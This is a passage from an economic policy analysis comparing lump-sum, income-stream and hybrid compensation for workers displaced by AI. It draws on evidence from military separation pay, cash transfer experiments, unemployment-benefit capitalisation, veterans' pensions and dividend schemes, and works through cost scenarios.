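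After the Cold War, the US armed forces cut their active-duty personnel from about 1.9 million to 1.5 million. From late 1991, people with roughly 7 to 15 years' service could volunteer to leave with either a lump sum or an income. The income lasted twice as long as the person had served, and the lump sum equaled six years of that income. *The Personal Discount Rate* (Pleeter and Warner, 2001) studied the choices of more than 65,000 people who left. The examples in the table come from *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments* (Horowitz, Tate and Warner, 2017).

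| Rank and service | Lump sum | Yearly income | Income valued at 7% | Share taking the lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlisted (E-5), 9 years | $22,283 | $3,714 for 18 years | $39,972 | 95% |
| Senior enlisted (E-7), 15 years | $51,216 | $8,536 for 30 years | $113,342 | 74% |
| Officer (O-3), 9 years | $46,219 | $7,703 for 18 years | $82,908 | 52% |
| Senior officer (O-4), 15 years | $94,114 | $15,686 for 30 years | $208,274 | 30% |

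About half of the officers and more than 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. The two offers had the same present value only at an interest rate of 17.5% to 19.8%, so taking the lump sum was like borrowing from the government at that rate. Pleeter and Warner calculate that the leavers' choices saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

Economists can use such choices to estimate people's discount rates. Horowitz and colleagues report averages of 10% to 19% for officers and 35% to 54% for enlisted personnel, depending on the statistical model. The enlisted figures are rough because nearly all of that group took the lump sum, and nobody offered them a less generous one to see whether they would still accept it.

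The claims handler's expected loss is worth about $256,000 at a discount rate of 2% but about $103,000 at 17%. If 17% were her own rate, she would accept any lump sum above $103,000 in place of payments that exactly matched her loss. In an account earning 2% above inflation, $103,000 would run out in the sixth year, when she was 50. The 17% rate slightly overstates the problem, because the military payments did not rise with prices. Inflation was about 3% at the time, so the equivalent rate for payments that do rise with prices is about 14%. At that rate she would accept $117,000, which would last about a year longer.

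Some leavers may have had good reasons to take the lump sum, such as a debt at an even higher interest rate or doubt that the government would keep paying. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that many were short of cash. The programme began suddenly, during a recession, and people had little time to save for the months after they left.

A later choice supports this explanation. Between 2001 and 2007, service members in their fifteenth year could take $30,000 immediately in return for a smaller pension. Their decisions implied average discount rates of only 4.3% above inflation for officers and 7.2% for enlisted personnel. They still had their jobs and years to prepare for retirement. They also differed from the 1990s leavers in other ways, so the shock of leaving may not explain the whole gap in discount rates. But workers displaced by AI would be in much the same position as the 1990s leavers,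 so a fund should expect many of them to take a lump sum even on poor terms.

### How a little cash affects the choice

In a Kenyan experiment, Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2026), *Structuring cash transfers*, tested whether having some cash changes what people choose. The 513 poor households in the study were each due to receive about $1,000 from GiveDirectly, and said whether they would prefer the money in one, two, four or twelve payments. About 36% wanted one payment, 63% wanted two, and only 0.4% wanted twelve monthly payments. Households could also ask for the payments to start later, and 27% did.

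Before asking households when they wanted their payments to start, GiveDirectly sent each one $35 to test the payment system. Half got it about four weeks before choosing and the other half about four days before. The second group had only about $6 more on hand when they chose, but they were 13.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a later start. At the end of the study, recipients tended to wish they had asked for the money later. The results suggest a fund should cover a worker's immediate bills before asking her to make a decision about the next twenty years.

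The Kenyans' preference for large payments is less relevant to her because they were choosing how to divide $1,000 within a year, often with a building project or a business in mind. Two payments of $500 are still close to a lump sum. Some did want to spread the money out to control their spending. GiveDirectly's *February 2023 update* (2023) quotes a Kenyan who would otherwise have "spent it anyhow". Even among people who wanted several instalments, two thirds wanted about half the money in the first one.

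### Unemployment benefits as capital for a business

France and Spain let unemployed people turn future benefits into capital for a business. In France, someone who starts a business can either keep her monthly benefit, which falls as the business begins to pay her, or take part of her remaining entitlement as capital. *Aide à la reprise ou à la création d'entreprise* (2025) puts that part at 60%. She gets half at the start and half six months later, if she is still running the business. With €17,000 of benefits left, she would receive two payments of €5,100. If the business closes, she can draw the benefits she did not convert.

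Most French founders choose the monthly benefit. Of those who started using one of the two options in 2021, about 39,000 took capital and 97,000 kept monthly payments, according to *Comment l'Assurance chômage soutient les créations d'entreprises* (2022), a study by Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance. Among those who took capital, 59% said they needed money to start, while 62% of those who stayed on monthly benefits wanted a regular income.

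The terms mattered too, because the capital was then worth only 45% of the remaining entitlement, while people on monthly benefits could eventually draw all of it. By the time their entitlement ended, the monthly group had received an average of €36,000 and the capital group €20,000, including any benefits drawn before they converted the rest. Since April 2025 the two options have been closer in value. *Circulaire chômage n° 2025-03 du 1er avril 2025* (2025) sets out a rule that also caps monthly benefits at 60% of the remaining entitlement, although people whose business has brought them no income can appeal.

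In Unédic's survey, 54% of people who took capital said their business was viable and earned them enough to live on, compared with 23% of those on monthly benefits. This is poor evidence that capital helps businesses succeed, because founders who expect to earn money quickly have a good reason to take capital, which their earnings will not reduce. People buying an existing business, for example, were more likely to choose capital.

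Spain has offered a similar option since 1985 and now lets people convert their whole entitlement. Cueto and Román (2025), in *Esquemas de incentivos a la entrada y sostenibilidad del autoempleo no orientados*, report that the number of users rose from about 12,000 in 2002 to 164,000 in 2008, after the government loosened the rules. By 2023 the number had fallen to 49,000, and the average payment was about €9,900. They cite a study of Spanish provinces that found the scheme had only a small effect on unemployment, probably because most users would have become self-employed anyway. By contrast, only one in four French founders said they would have done so without the benefits, though people who have received help may overstate how much they needed it.

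Start-up capital can also draw people away from ordinary jobs. Garcia-Cabo, Madera and Xie (2025), in *Self-Employment Promotion as Active Labor Market Policy*, simulated a fourfold increase in this capital in an economy resembling Spain's. Unemployment fell by about five percentage points, but the share of people working for an employer fell by 21 points. An effect that large is hard to believe, since fewer people used Spain's scheme after it became more generous in 2015. The simulation is still a reason not to count every new business as an extra job.

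### Canada's injured veterans

In 2006 Canada stopped offering monthly disability pensions to newly injured veterans. According to the Veterans Ombudsman's *Financial Compensation for Canadian Veterans* (2020), the government replaced them with a lump sum for pain and suffering and a separate benefit for lost earnings.

A lump sum can be a bad exchange for the young. Suppose the government offers $250,000 in place of a pension of $1,000 a month for life. At a discount rate of 2%, the pension is worth about $398,000 to a 25-year-old who lives to 80, so she loses nearly $150,000 by taking the lump sum. The same pension is worth about $108,000 to a 70-year-old who lives to 80, so he gains about $142,000.

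Injured veterans sued the government in 2012, arguing that the new benefits were worth less than the old pensions. In a committee hearing published by openparliament.ca, a member of parliament objected that nobody could rely on a steady income from investing the lump sum, and called it "neither fish nor fowl". The minister responsible disagreed, and Disabled World carried his announcement that 69% of injured veterans preferred the lump sum. The figure came from an internal survey by the department that ran the scheme, and almost a third did not say they preferred the lump sum.

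Later rules from Veterans Affairs Canada let veterans ask for annual payments or a partial lump sum, but anyone who did not choose in time got the whole lump sum. The government reversed that default in April 2019, so veterans now receive a monthly payment for life unless they ask for a lump sum in writing. Officials said in another hearing on openparliament.ca that they also planned to check the file of everyone who had already received a lump sum and make up the difference if a monthly payment would have been worth more.

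The Veterans Ombudsman's *Full and Fair Payment of Pain and Suffering Compensation* (2024) found that, under the new system, a veteran's estate receives the full lump sum only if the veteran chose it before dying. If a veteran dies before choosing and leaves no spouse, partner or dependent child, the rest of the money goes unpaid. A fund for displaced workers could avoid this problem by paying any remaining instalments to the worker's estate.

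### When choice raises the cost

A witness in a third Canadian hearing on openparliament.ca said that a veteran who does not expect to live long would want the lump sum, while a young one might get more from a pension. If many people choose this way, the payer ends up giving lifelong incomes to those who will draw them longest, which economists call adverse selection. Finkelstein and Poterba found evidence of it in 2004 among British pensioners, who tended to live longer if they had bought annuities with larger payments in later years.

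For displaced workers, differences in job prospects may matter more than differences in lifespan. Suppose a fund lets 100 workers like the claims handler choose between $256,000 now and an income that covers their actual losses until 65. Twenty of them will recover within two years and five will never work again. If all the workers can foresee their own outcomes, the 20 will take the lump sum, although they will lose only $55,000 each. The five will take the income, which will cost the fund $1,145,000 per worker. The total cost will be about $30 million, compared with $26 million if everyone had to take the income.

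Real workers cannot predict their careers that well, so the extra cost would be smaller. The fund could also avoid most of it by offering only fixed payments. An income of $15,700 a year for twenty years, with any remaining payments going to her estate, has the same present value as a $256,000 lump sum, whoever chooses it. But neither option would then adjust if the forecast of her loss proved wrong.

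### Rules for offering a choice

An income stream is the safer default, because a worker can exchange future payments for cash later but cannot recover a lump sum she has spent. The fund could start monthly payments within two weeks of approving her claim and continue them unless she asks in writing for cash. The default matters most to people who do not know their options. In France, 10% of founders on monthly benefits said the main reason they had not taken a lump sum was that they had not heard of it.

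A waiting period would prevent workers from making the decision in the first few weeks. The fund could refuse to convert any payments for three months, then let the claims handler apply at any time. Canada does not let veterans choose the lump sum when they first apply, and the Ombudsman considers this fair. In the US, by contrast, PBGC does not let people change their pension choice after the date of their first payment. Waiting three months would cost the claims handler about $625 in credit card interest. The fund could make an exception for urgent debts and course fees by paying the lender or college directly.

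Independent advice would help her understand what she was giving up. The fund could pay for two hours with an adviser who sells no investments and earns the same fee whatever she decides. The adviser would have to show her both offers in dollars, such as $256,000 today or $15,700 a year until she is 65, and ask who would manage the money as she got older. But when the US military sent a pamphlet to everyone affected by the 1990s cuts and offered individual counselling, most leavers still took the lump sum.

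Paying in stages limits how much money a failed plan can use up. Under a version of the French rule, the fund could pay $10,000 of the claims handler's $20,000 nursing course when she enrols and the other $10,000 when she starts the second half. If she dropped out before then, the unspent $10,000 would go back into her monthly payments. A founder paid this way has a reason to keep a failing business open until the second payment arrives. France also now refuses the second payment to anyone who has taken a full-time permanent job, so a founder who gives up the business for such a job before then loses that money.

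Partial conversion would let the claims handler take some of the money as a lump sum and the rest as income. American service members who retire under the newer military pension system can convert 25% or 50% of the pension they are due before about age 67. If she converted a quarter of her $15,700 a year at a discount rate of 2%, she would get about $64,000. She could clear her credit cards, pay for the course and still receive $11,775 a year.

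The rule has to fix the discount rate as well as the share. Horowitz and colleagues report that the US Department of Defense chose an initial rate of almost 7% above inflation, while private pension plans had to use rates below 2%. At 7%, the claims handler would get only about $42,000 for the same quarter of her income. In discussing fairness, Horowitz and colleagues cite the American Academy of Actuaries, which pointed out that a higher rate produces a lump sum below the pension's value on financial markets. They also mention the view that an extra option cannot be unfair because nobody has to take it, which is less convincing if the people who take it are short of cash and the payer saves money whenever they do. A fund could remove this conflict of interest by converting payments at the rate it expects to earn on its own investments.

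These protections will do little good if a worker can sell her future payments. Many Americans who win compensation for an injury receive it as regular payments over decades, and some companies buy those payments for cash. In 2015 The Washington Post reported on a Baltimore woman who had received such a settlement for childhood lead poisoning. She sold payments totalling about $574,000, with a present value of about $338,000, for less than $63,000. A judge had to approve such sales, but that requirement alone did not guarantee her a fair price.

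A complete ban on sales would prevent deals like this, but it could leave a worker in an emergency with only a credit card or payday loan. The fund could instead require her to offer it the payments first, and could limit sales to a quarter of her remaining income in any five-year period. A company offering $20,000 would find few sellers if the fund would pay $64,000 for the same payments.

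## Providing an income when jobs do not return

Severance pay, unemployment insurance and wage insurance suit people who will eventually find another job. If AI took over the claims handler's work and most of the jobs she could move to, $256,000 would replace her old salary for less than four years. After that she would still need an income, and nobody could tell her for how long.

Retraining and job-search help would also achieve less if jobs do not return. If 100 people are competing for 20 vacancies, a course might move one of them from fiftieth to tenth in the queue, but 80 would still have no job. In the interview *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers* (Fradkin and Benzell, 2026), Marinescu cites research showing that job-search help stops working when many people in one labour market receive it, because they compete for the same openings.

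Payments based on former wages also become harder to defend. Anthropic (2026), an AI company, argues in its economic policy framework that if displacement lasts for years, benefits should converge on a common floor instead of tracking past earnings. A graduate who has never found a job needs food and housing as much as a former manager does. But the claims handler's mortgage costs $21,600 a year, so she could lose the house if her benefit suddenly dropped to a floor of $15,000. If it started at $35,000, half her old pay, and fell by $5,000 a year, it would cover the mortgage for three years and give her time to sell.

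### Marinescu's two-tier plan

Marinescu does not think a massive net loss of jobs is the most likely outcome, so her plan has one part for temporary disruption and another for a lasting shortage of jobs. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, gives workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, the Digital Dividend, is a small, unconditional cash payment to everyone that the government could increase if jobs became permanently scarce. In the interview, she suggests paying for it with a small sales tax on digital companies. The government would invest the revenue in a fund and pay out the returns.

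She wants both parts in place early. American lawmakers may take years to agree on a new programme, and much of the existing safety net, including food stamps for most adults without children, depends on having a job or looking for one. People may also be more willing to share the gains before they know who will receive them.

OpenAI has proposed a similar plan, with dividends for citizens and a safety net that expands automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board, and both companies have a direct interest in how governments tax AI.

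#### Whether a government could afford it

Fradkin objects that the United States cannot afford a basic income large enough to live on, and that jobs may disappear well before AI has made the country rich enough to pay for one. The arithmetic supports him. Paying $15,000 a year to about 270 million adults would cost $4 trillion, about an eighth of US GDP. If AI added half a percentage point to growth every year for five years, annual output would end up about $800 billion higher. Even if the government taxed away the whole gain, it could pay each adult only about $3,000 a year.

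A fund would grow too slowly to close that gap. If a digital tax raised $50 billion a year and the fund earned 4% above inflation, it would hold about $600 billion after ten years. The returns would pay each adult about $90 a year. A government facing mass unemployment would therefore have to pay most of the dividend directly from taxes, or pay fewer people. Limiting the $15,000 to 20 million people without work would cost $300 billion a year. These people would lose the payment when they found a job, although that matters less when there are few jobs. Marinescu accepts that the payment might not be fully universal.

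#### When to move from insurance to a dividend

The change to a permanent income should depend on whether jobs are coming back, which a single unemployment figure cannot show. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020 but was below 4% two years later. A government that had introduced a permanent income when unemployment reached 10% would have been responding to a temporary shock.

Anthropic's framework sets out three levels of disruption: unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any historical peak. At the second level, the government would extend unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had used it up. It would consider a universal income or a national wealth fund only at the third level. Anthropic would also watch wages, the share of adults in the labour force and the share of national income that goes to workers.

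How long people stay unemployed seems the most useful addition. If 60% of displaced workers were still without a job after two years, and vacancies had not recovered although the economy was growing, a government would have good reason to stop treating the problem as a recession. It would still have to keep the insurance going until the dividend was large enough to live on, because otherwise the claims handler could go from $35,000 a year in benefits to a dividend of $90.

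### Lasting payments in Alaska and among the Eastern Cherokee

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a state investment fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no fall in the share of people with a job, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up partly because residents spent the money locally and so created work for one another. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on, so we cannot tell from this result how many people would stop working if they received $15,000 a year.

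The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, has shared its casino profits with all its members since the 1990s. *Long-term Outcomes of Childhood Family Income Supplements on Adult Functioning* (Copeland, Tong and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,266 people who grew up in the area. Those whose families had received the payments reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression as adults, and had better physical health and finances. This is encouraging evidence for a lasting income, but the payments may not explain all of the difference, because families were paid according to tribal membership rather than at random, and the casino also brought jobs. The study also measured outcomes for recipients' children, not for adults who had lost a career.

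Adults in the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians receive casino money twice a year. A 2011 study by Bruckner and colleagues found that accidental deaths in the tribe rose well above the expected level in the months of large payments, possibly because people drove more and used more alcohol and drugs. This is a reason to prefer monthly payments to one or two large ones a year.

#### Large sums at eighteen

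The tribe invests children's shares in a trust. It used to pay out the whole balance when they turned 18 and finished high school. By the mid-2010s an 18-year-old received about $130,000 after about $40,000 in federal tax. Tribal leaders worried about the tax and about the effect of so much money on someone so young.

They have moved towards smaller payments ever since. GGB News' *Cherokees approve installments for minors* reports a change to three instalments, at 18, 21 and 25, that would let each person eventually keep $109,000 more. That is far more than the old tax bill, so much of the gain presumably came from leaving money invested for longer. According to the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026), payments later came at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25, and since April 2026 members have been able to make a withdrawal every year from 18. StockTrak's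 *How your minors trust fund is managed* puts the annual withdrawal at $60,000 and adds that members can leave the money invested until they are 65.

The tribe has more experience than almost anyone of giving large sums to young adults, and it chose to pay them in instalments. It did so partly for tax reasons, however, and the new rules are not evidence that people who received instalments became happier than those who received one cheque.

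### Keeping up with prices and with other people's incomes

An income that may have to last for decades needs a rule for how it will grow. If the claims handler received a fixed $15,000 a year and prices rose by 3% a year, after 20 years her payment would buy only what $8,300 buys today:

$15,000 / 1.03²⁰ ≈ $8,300

Alaska's dividend has lost even more purchasing power. It was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much.

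Linking the payment to prices solves this problem, but the payment can still fall behind average income. Suppose average income is $60,000 and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, while prices rise by 3%. The claims handler's payment starts at a quarter of the average. If it rises only with prices, she can buy as much as before, but after 20 years it falls to 17% of the average. If AI made average income grow by 5% a year after adjusting for inflation, it would fall to about 9%.

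The table shows her income after 20 years under five rules. Average income by then is about $159,000. The last two rows assume she owns shares that pay her $15,000 in dividends at the start.

| How the payment grows | Payment after 20 years | In today's money | Share of average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $15,000 | $8,300 | 9% |
| With prices, 3% a year | $27,100 | $15,000 | 17% |
| With average incomes, 5% a year | $39,800 | $22,000 | 25% |
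| With company dividends, 7% a year | $58,000 | $32,100 | 36% |
| With company dividends, 2% a year | $22,300 | $12,300 | 14% |

Falling behind other people matters most when buying things in short supply, such as housing. If rent took half of her $15,000 at the start and then rose with average incomes, it would take $19,900 of her $27,100 after 20 years. The remaining $7,200 would buy what $4,000 buys now, compared with the $7,500 she had left after rent at the start. A government could prevent this by linking payments to average incomes, but its costs would then rise as fast as the economy.

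### Owning a share of the profits

A capital stake automatically raises her income if profits grow faster than wages, but only if she owns shares in the companies that earn those profits. Shares in the insurer that laid her off would be of little use if a new AI company took its customers. Owning shares only in AI companies is also risky, because competition could force them to sell AI cheaply, leaving most of the gains to the businesses that use it. A fund that owned shares in companies across the world would benefit in either case.

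A stake held in shares is in effect a lump sum if the displaced worker can sell it, and an income stream that varies if she can spend only the dividends.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the options by how much control they give citizens. With a basic income, people depend on the government to keep taxing companies and passing on the money. With a national wealth fund, the government is also a shareholder and receives dividends wherever a company moves. With individual stakes, the dividends go straight to citizens, who may also be able to vote as shareholders. The paper points out that people could use a basic income to buy shares themselves. The case for giving them shares instead is that many would save too little, that concentrated ownership could give a few people too much power, and that a large fund can invest more cheaply.

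*Universal Basic Capital*, by Berggruen and Gardels, argues for individual stakes because they would give everyone a share of AI's gains and avoid the resentment that handouts can cause. It points to Australia, where compulsory pension saving has built up nearly $4.2 trillion. But Australian employers' contributions are a percentage of wages, so they stop when someone loses her job. Berggruen and Gardels acknowledge that a fund for people without work would need another source of money.

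The main difficulty is the amount of capital required. At a payout of 4% a year, the claims handler would need $375,000 in shares to receive $15,000 a year. The new federal investment accounts for American children start with $1,000, which would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years at 5% a year above inflation. Anthropic, which wants to extend the accounts to all working-age adults, concedes that they grow slowly and would not cushion job losses that happen soon.

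#### When share prices fall

Suppose the price of her $375,000 stake falls by 40%, to $225,000. If she lives only on dividends, she may lose much less than 40% of her income. In 2009, after American share prices had more than halved, large companies' dividends fell by about a fifth. The fall does more harm if she has to sell shares to raise $15,000 a year. If her shares then returned 4% a year above inflation, $375,000 would have lasted indefinitely, but $225,000 would run out in the 24th year, when she was 68.

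A fund can make the fall gradual by paying 4% of its average value over the past five years. Her income would then drop to $13,800 in the first year and to $9,000 by the fifth if prices did not recover. She would have more time to adjust, but she would still end up losing 40% of her income.

Someone else can also take on the risk. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' *Minors Trust Fund FAQ 2024* (2024) explains that the Tribal Council guarantees the casino money paid into each child's account, but not the investment gains. The tribe is also meant to move 17-year-olds' savings into a safe account before they can withdraw the money. *Staggered payments for Cherokee Minors’ Fund* describes a lawsuit claiming that the tribe failed to do this in 2008 and that 138 young people lost about $22,000 each. A displaced worker who had to start selling shares in a year like 2008 could not wait for prices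 to recover.

### Whether the payments will keep coming

In 2012 John Wyllie won $5,000 a week for life from Publishers Clearing House, an American company that ran prize draws to sell magazines. He retired and bought a property, but in January 2025 his yearly cheque for $260,000 did not arrive. McGraw Hill's *Publishers Clearing House Bankruptcy Leaves Past Winners Unpaid* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy that April, with debts of $50 million to $100 million and assets of $1 million to $10 million. Ten winners were among its largest unsecured creditors, meaning that no particular asset backed their claims. The new owner agreed to pay only prizes awarded after 15 July.

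The company used to buy annuities in advance to cover its prizes, but it stopped after 2003. After that, winners' payments depended on magazine sales decades into the future. Workers would be in the same position if a compensation fund relied on new contributions from AI companies every year.

Governments rarely collapse, but they can decide to cut the payments. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its oil fund but not the dividend residents receive from it. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no right to a payment unless lawmakers approved it. But Trammell and Ho note that nearly every developed country has long supported elderly and disabled people whose work employers do not value highly. They see no reason such support couldn't last indefinitely, though they understand why people might want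 a stronger guarantee.

Even a small yearly risk of cancellation greatly reduces the value of a long-term income. An inflation-linked income of $15,000 a year for 20 years is worth about $245,000 at a real discount rate of 2%. If a government had a 3% chance each year of cancelling it for good, the chance of cancellation within 20 years would be 46%, and the expected value would fall to about $185,000. Someone who believed those odds would do better with a secure $200,000 now.

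Later governments cannot cut a lump sum that a worker has already received, but the sum also does not increase if she needs more support than expected. The claims handler could draw $15,000 a year from $245,000 until she was 65. If she turned out to need $30,000 a year, the money would last only until she was 54.

There are three main ways to make an income more secure without paying it all at once. The figures in the table are for the same 20-year income.

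| | Money needed at the start | Main danger | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entitlement | None | A later government cuts it | Voters and, in some countries, the constitution |
| Prefunded trust | About $245,000 per worker | Poor investments, or a law that changes the trust's rules | Money kept apart from the payer's own assets |
| Purchased annuity | About $245,000 plus the insurer's charges | The insurer fails | State guarantee schemes, often up to $250,000 |

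A purchased annuity would have protected the Publishers Clearing House winners best, because the insurer would have owed them the money regardless of magazine sales. An annuity suits an employer or private fund that might not exist in 20 years. But American insurers rarely sell annuities linked to prices, let alone to average incomes, so the worker would usually have to accept a fixed yearly increase.

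A trust can hold shares and pay more when profits rise, but setting aside $245,000 for each of a million workers would take $245 billion before the first payment. If displacement were widespread, only a legal entitlement could start on a large enough scale, because the government could pay each year's income from that year's taxes. The government could also build up a reserve to keep payments going for a few years if tax revenue fell, which could make the entitlement harder to cut.

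### What money cannot replace

Even a reliable income might leave people worse off than a job that paid the same. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) tested this among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not work legally and had little to do. For eight weeks, one group received 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for answering a five-minute survey. Another group earned the same amount by working about three days a week. On each working day, they walked around their part of the camp four times and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. A comparison group received 50 taka a week for the survey.

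The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and three other measures into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 points. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be due to chance, even though the money was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume. The workers also felt ill less often and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic.

Only life satisfaction rose clearly in both groups. Similarly, Swedish lottery winnings improved how people judged their lives but did little for their mental health. A government that evaluated a permanent income only by life satisfaction might therefore miss much of what people had lost.

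At the end, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week. About 70% were willing to work it without pay, and more than half turned down 200 taka (about $2.50), roughly their average savings, in order to keep working.

The reason the job helped is less clear. Workers had hardly any more conversations than people who received cash, and giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference. The strongest evidence comes from how people ranked their own value to their families. Men ranked themselves higher when they worked and lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases. If the same were true of displaced office workers, men might find a permanent income harder to accept than women.

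Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other places and kinds of work. The refugees had fled mass violence, more than three quarters of them had symptoms of depression, and the job was short, part-time and free of pressure. The cash also lasted only eight weeks, so the experiment cannot show how people would adapt to a guaranteed income for life. The claims handler could spend her time on friends, hobbies or volunteering, which might replace some of what work gave her. If most of her neighbours were also living on a dividend, she might feel less ashamed of not having a job.

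Still, the results support offering paid work alongside an income. Brookings notes that many current proposals would temporarily replace people's income but not their sense of purpose or social connection, and Democracy Journal's *An economic dignity compact for the AI age* calls for more jobs that are meaningful to workers and the people they help. Anthropic suggests care, teaching and community work, but acknowledges that valuing work for more than its pay is a moral judgement not everyone shares. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a bill in the House of Representatives that would automatically raise a tax on AI companies as unemployment rose and spend the money on creating jobs.

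Such jobs cost more than cash payments because somebody has to organise and supervise them. If the income depended on working, a worker too ill to take one of these jobs would get nothing. A fixed income would support her, and it would let the claims handler take a part-time job in a care home without losing any of the payment.

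## Three worked schemes and how to test them

A fund has to decide how to pay the claims handler before anyone knows whether she will work again. Three outcomes cover most of the possibilities: she finds a job at her old salary after six months, takes a job that pays 20% less until she is 65, or never returns to paid work. The fund could design a lump sum, an income stream or a hybrid for any of these outcomes, and the form of payment matters most if the fund plans for the wrong one.

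### What each scheme would pay

The table shows the payments that would fully replace her lost wages if the fund could foresee her future. The amounts are in today's money, the real discount rate is 2%, and yearly payments arrive at the end of each year. The figures exclude tax, severance pay and unemployment benefits. In each row, all three schemes have the same present value, equal to the lump sum.

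| Her future | Lump sum | Income stream | Hybrid | Cost for one million workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old salary after six months | $34,000 | $35,000 for one year | $28,500 now, then $5,900 after a year | $34 billion |
| Pay 20% lower until 65 | $256,000 | $15,700 a year for 20 years | $28,500 now, then $13,900 a year for 20 years | $256 billion |
| No more paid work | $1,145,000 | $70,000 a year for 20 years | $28,500 now, then $68,300 a year for 20 years | $1,145 billion |

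Her worst case might be less severe than the one in the last row. If she never found comparable work but took a part-time job at $30,000, she would lose $40,000 a year, and replacing that for twenty years would cost about $654,000.

The form of payment affects when the fund needs the money. For a million workers with a 20% pay cut, lump sums would cost $256 billion immediately. In the first year, hybrids would cost about $42 billion and streams about $16 billion. But if another million workers qualified every year, the stream payments would accumulate, and from the seventeenth year they would cost more per year than lump sums.

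The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million long-serving American workers displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.1 million a year. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines scenarios in which AI eventually reduces the number of American workers by 2% or 6%, but does not estimate how likely either is. With about 160 million workers, a 2% fall is 3.2 million people, and compensating each of them for a 20% pay cut would cost about $820 billion. A 6% fall is 9.6 million people. If none of them worked again, replacing all their lost wages would cost about $11 trillion, or a third of a year's GDP, although the job losses would be spread over three decades. At that scale, a government would almost certainly pay less than the full loss.

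### Setting the hybrid's upfront payment

The $28,500 covers expenses that monthly payments would handle badly. It consists of $10,000 to clear the claims handler's credit cards, $5,000 in case she has to move for work, and $13,500 for three months' spending at $4,500 a month. The amount is a judgement, because no trial has tested an upfront payment calculated this way.

The number of months of spending paid upfront is the easiest part to change. Each extra month would reduce her later income by about $275 a year. With six months instead of three, she would get $42,000 at the start and $13,100 a year.

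Three months' spending money should be enough for six months without work if she also receives unemployment benefits. She would need $27,000 for ordinary spending over those six months. After paying off her cards and setting aside the moving money, she would have $13,500 from the upfront payment, about $7,000 from the monthly payments and $17,500 in unemployment benefits, for a total of $38,000. Under the pure stream, she would have about $25,400 and still owe $10,000 on her cards at 25% interest.

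People with debts would get more upfront but a smaller income afterwards, so they would receive the same present value as careful savers, although the larger upfront payment may seem unfair to savers. The fund should count only debts that existed when the employer announced the layoff, so that nobody gains by borrowing before making a claim. It could also hold the moving money until the worker signs a lease, and add about $300 a year to her income if she stays where she is.

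### What she receives if the forecast is wrong

Suppose the fund plans for the 20% pay cut. If all its payments are fixed, she receives $256,000 in present value whatever happens. The stream and the hybrid have an advantage only if the fund can change the later payments. In the next table, the fund reviews her case after two years. It stops the payments if she is earning her old salary again. If she has no work, it raises them to $35,000 a year, which is half her old pay.

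| What happens | Her loss | Lump sum | Stream with review | Hybrid with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old salary after six months | $34,000 | $256,000 | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Pay 20% lower until 65 | $256,000 | $256,000 | $256,000 | $256,000 |
| No more paid work | $1,145,000 | $256,000 | $535,000 | $560,000 |
| One million workers, mixed outcomes | $256 billion | $256 billion | $225 billion | $231 billion |

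The last row assumes that 200,000 workers recover quickly, 750,000 have the lasting pay cut and 50,000 never work again. The hybrid with a review costs $25 billion less than the lump sum and pays more than twice as much to the people with the largest losses, though this covers only about half of what they lost.

Compared with the lump sum, the hybrid saves the fund about $200,000 on each person who recovers and costs it about $300,000 more for each person who never works again. It is therefore cheaper only if at least three people recover for every two who never work again. If half of the million workers never worked again and the rest had the lasting pay cut, the hybrid would cost about $408 billion.

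Planning for a quick recovery would be the more harmful mistake for her. If the fund paid $34,000 and closed her case, but her pay stayed 20% lower, the payment would cover about 13% of her loss.

A review also gives the worker a strong incentive to delay taking a well-paid job. If she were offered one at her old salary shortly before the review, accepting it would cost her future payments worth about $208,000. The fund could halve that penalty by letting people who recover keep half of their remaining payments. But each quick recovery would then cost the fund $156,000, and the total for a million workers would rise from $231 billion to $251 billion, wiping out most of the money saved by the review.

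### Which form suits each future

If she finds an equally good job after six months, existing programmes could cover her loss without a new fund. Severance of one week's pay per year of service and six months of unemployment benefits would give her $37,700, slightly more than the $35,000 she lost. A fund could help most by making up the shortfall for people with short service or a bankrupt employer. If the fund does pay extra, the Ethiopian factory experiment is evidence for using a few monthly instalments, which kept more women in wage work than a lump sum did.

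The hybrid looks best for a lasting pay cut because she can clear expensive debts at once, she has a regular income for the mortgage, and the fund can correct a bad forecast. No study shows that it would make her happier, and the Swedish lottery study found no good evidence that regular payments do more for life satisfaction than a lump sum does. A fund that could not afford reviews, or could not promise to exist in twenty years, would have a reasonable case for paying her the whole $256,000 immediately.

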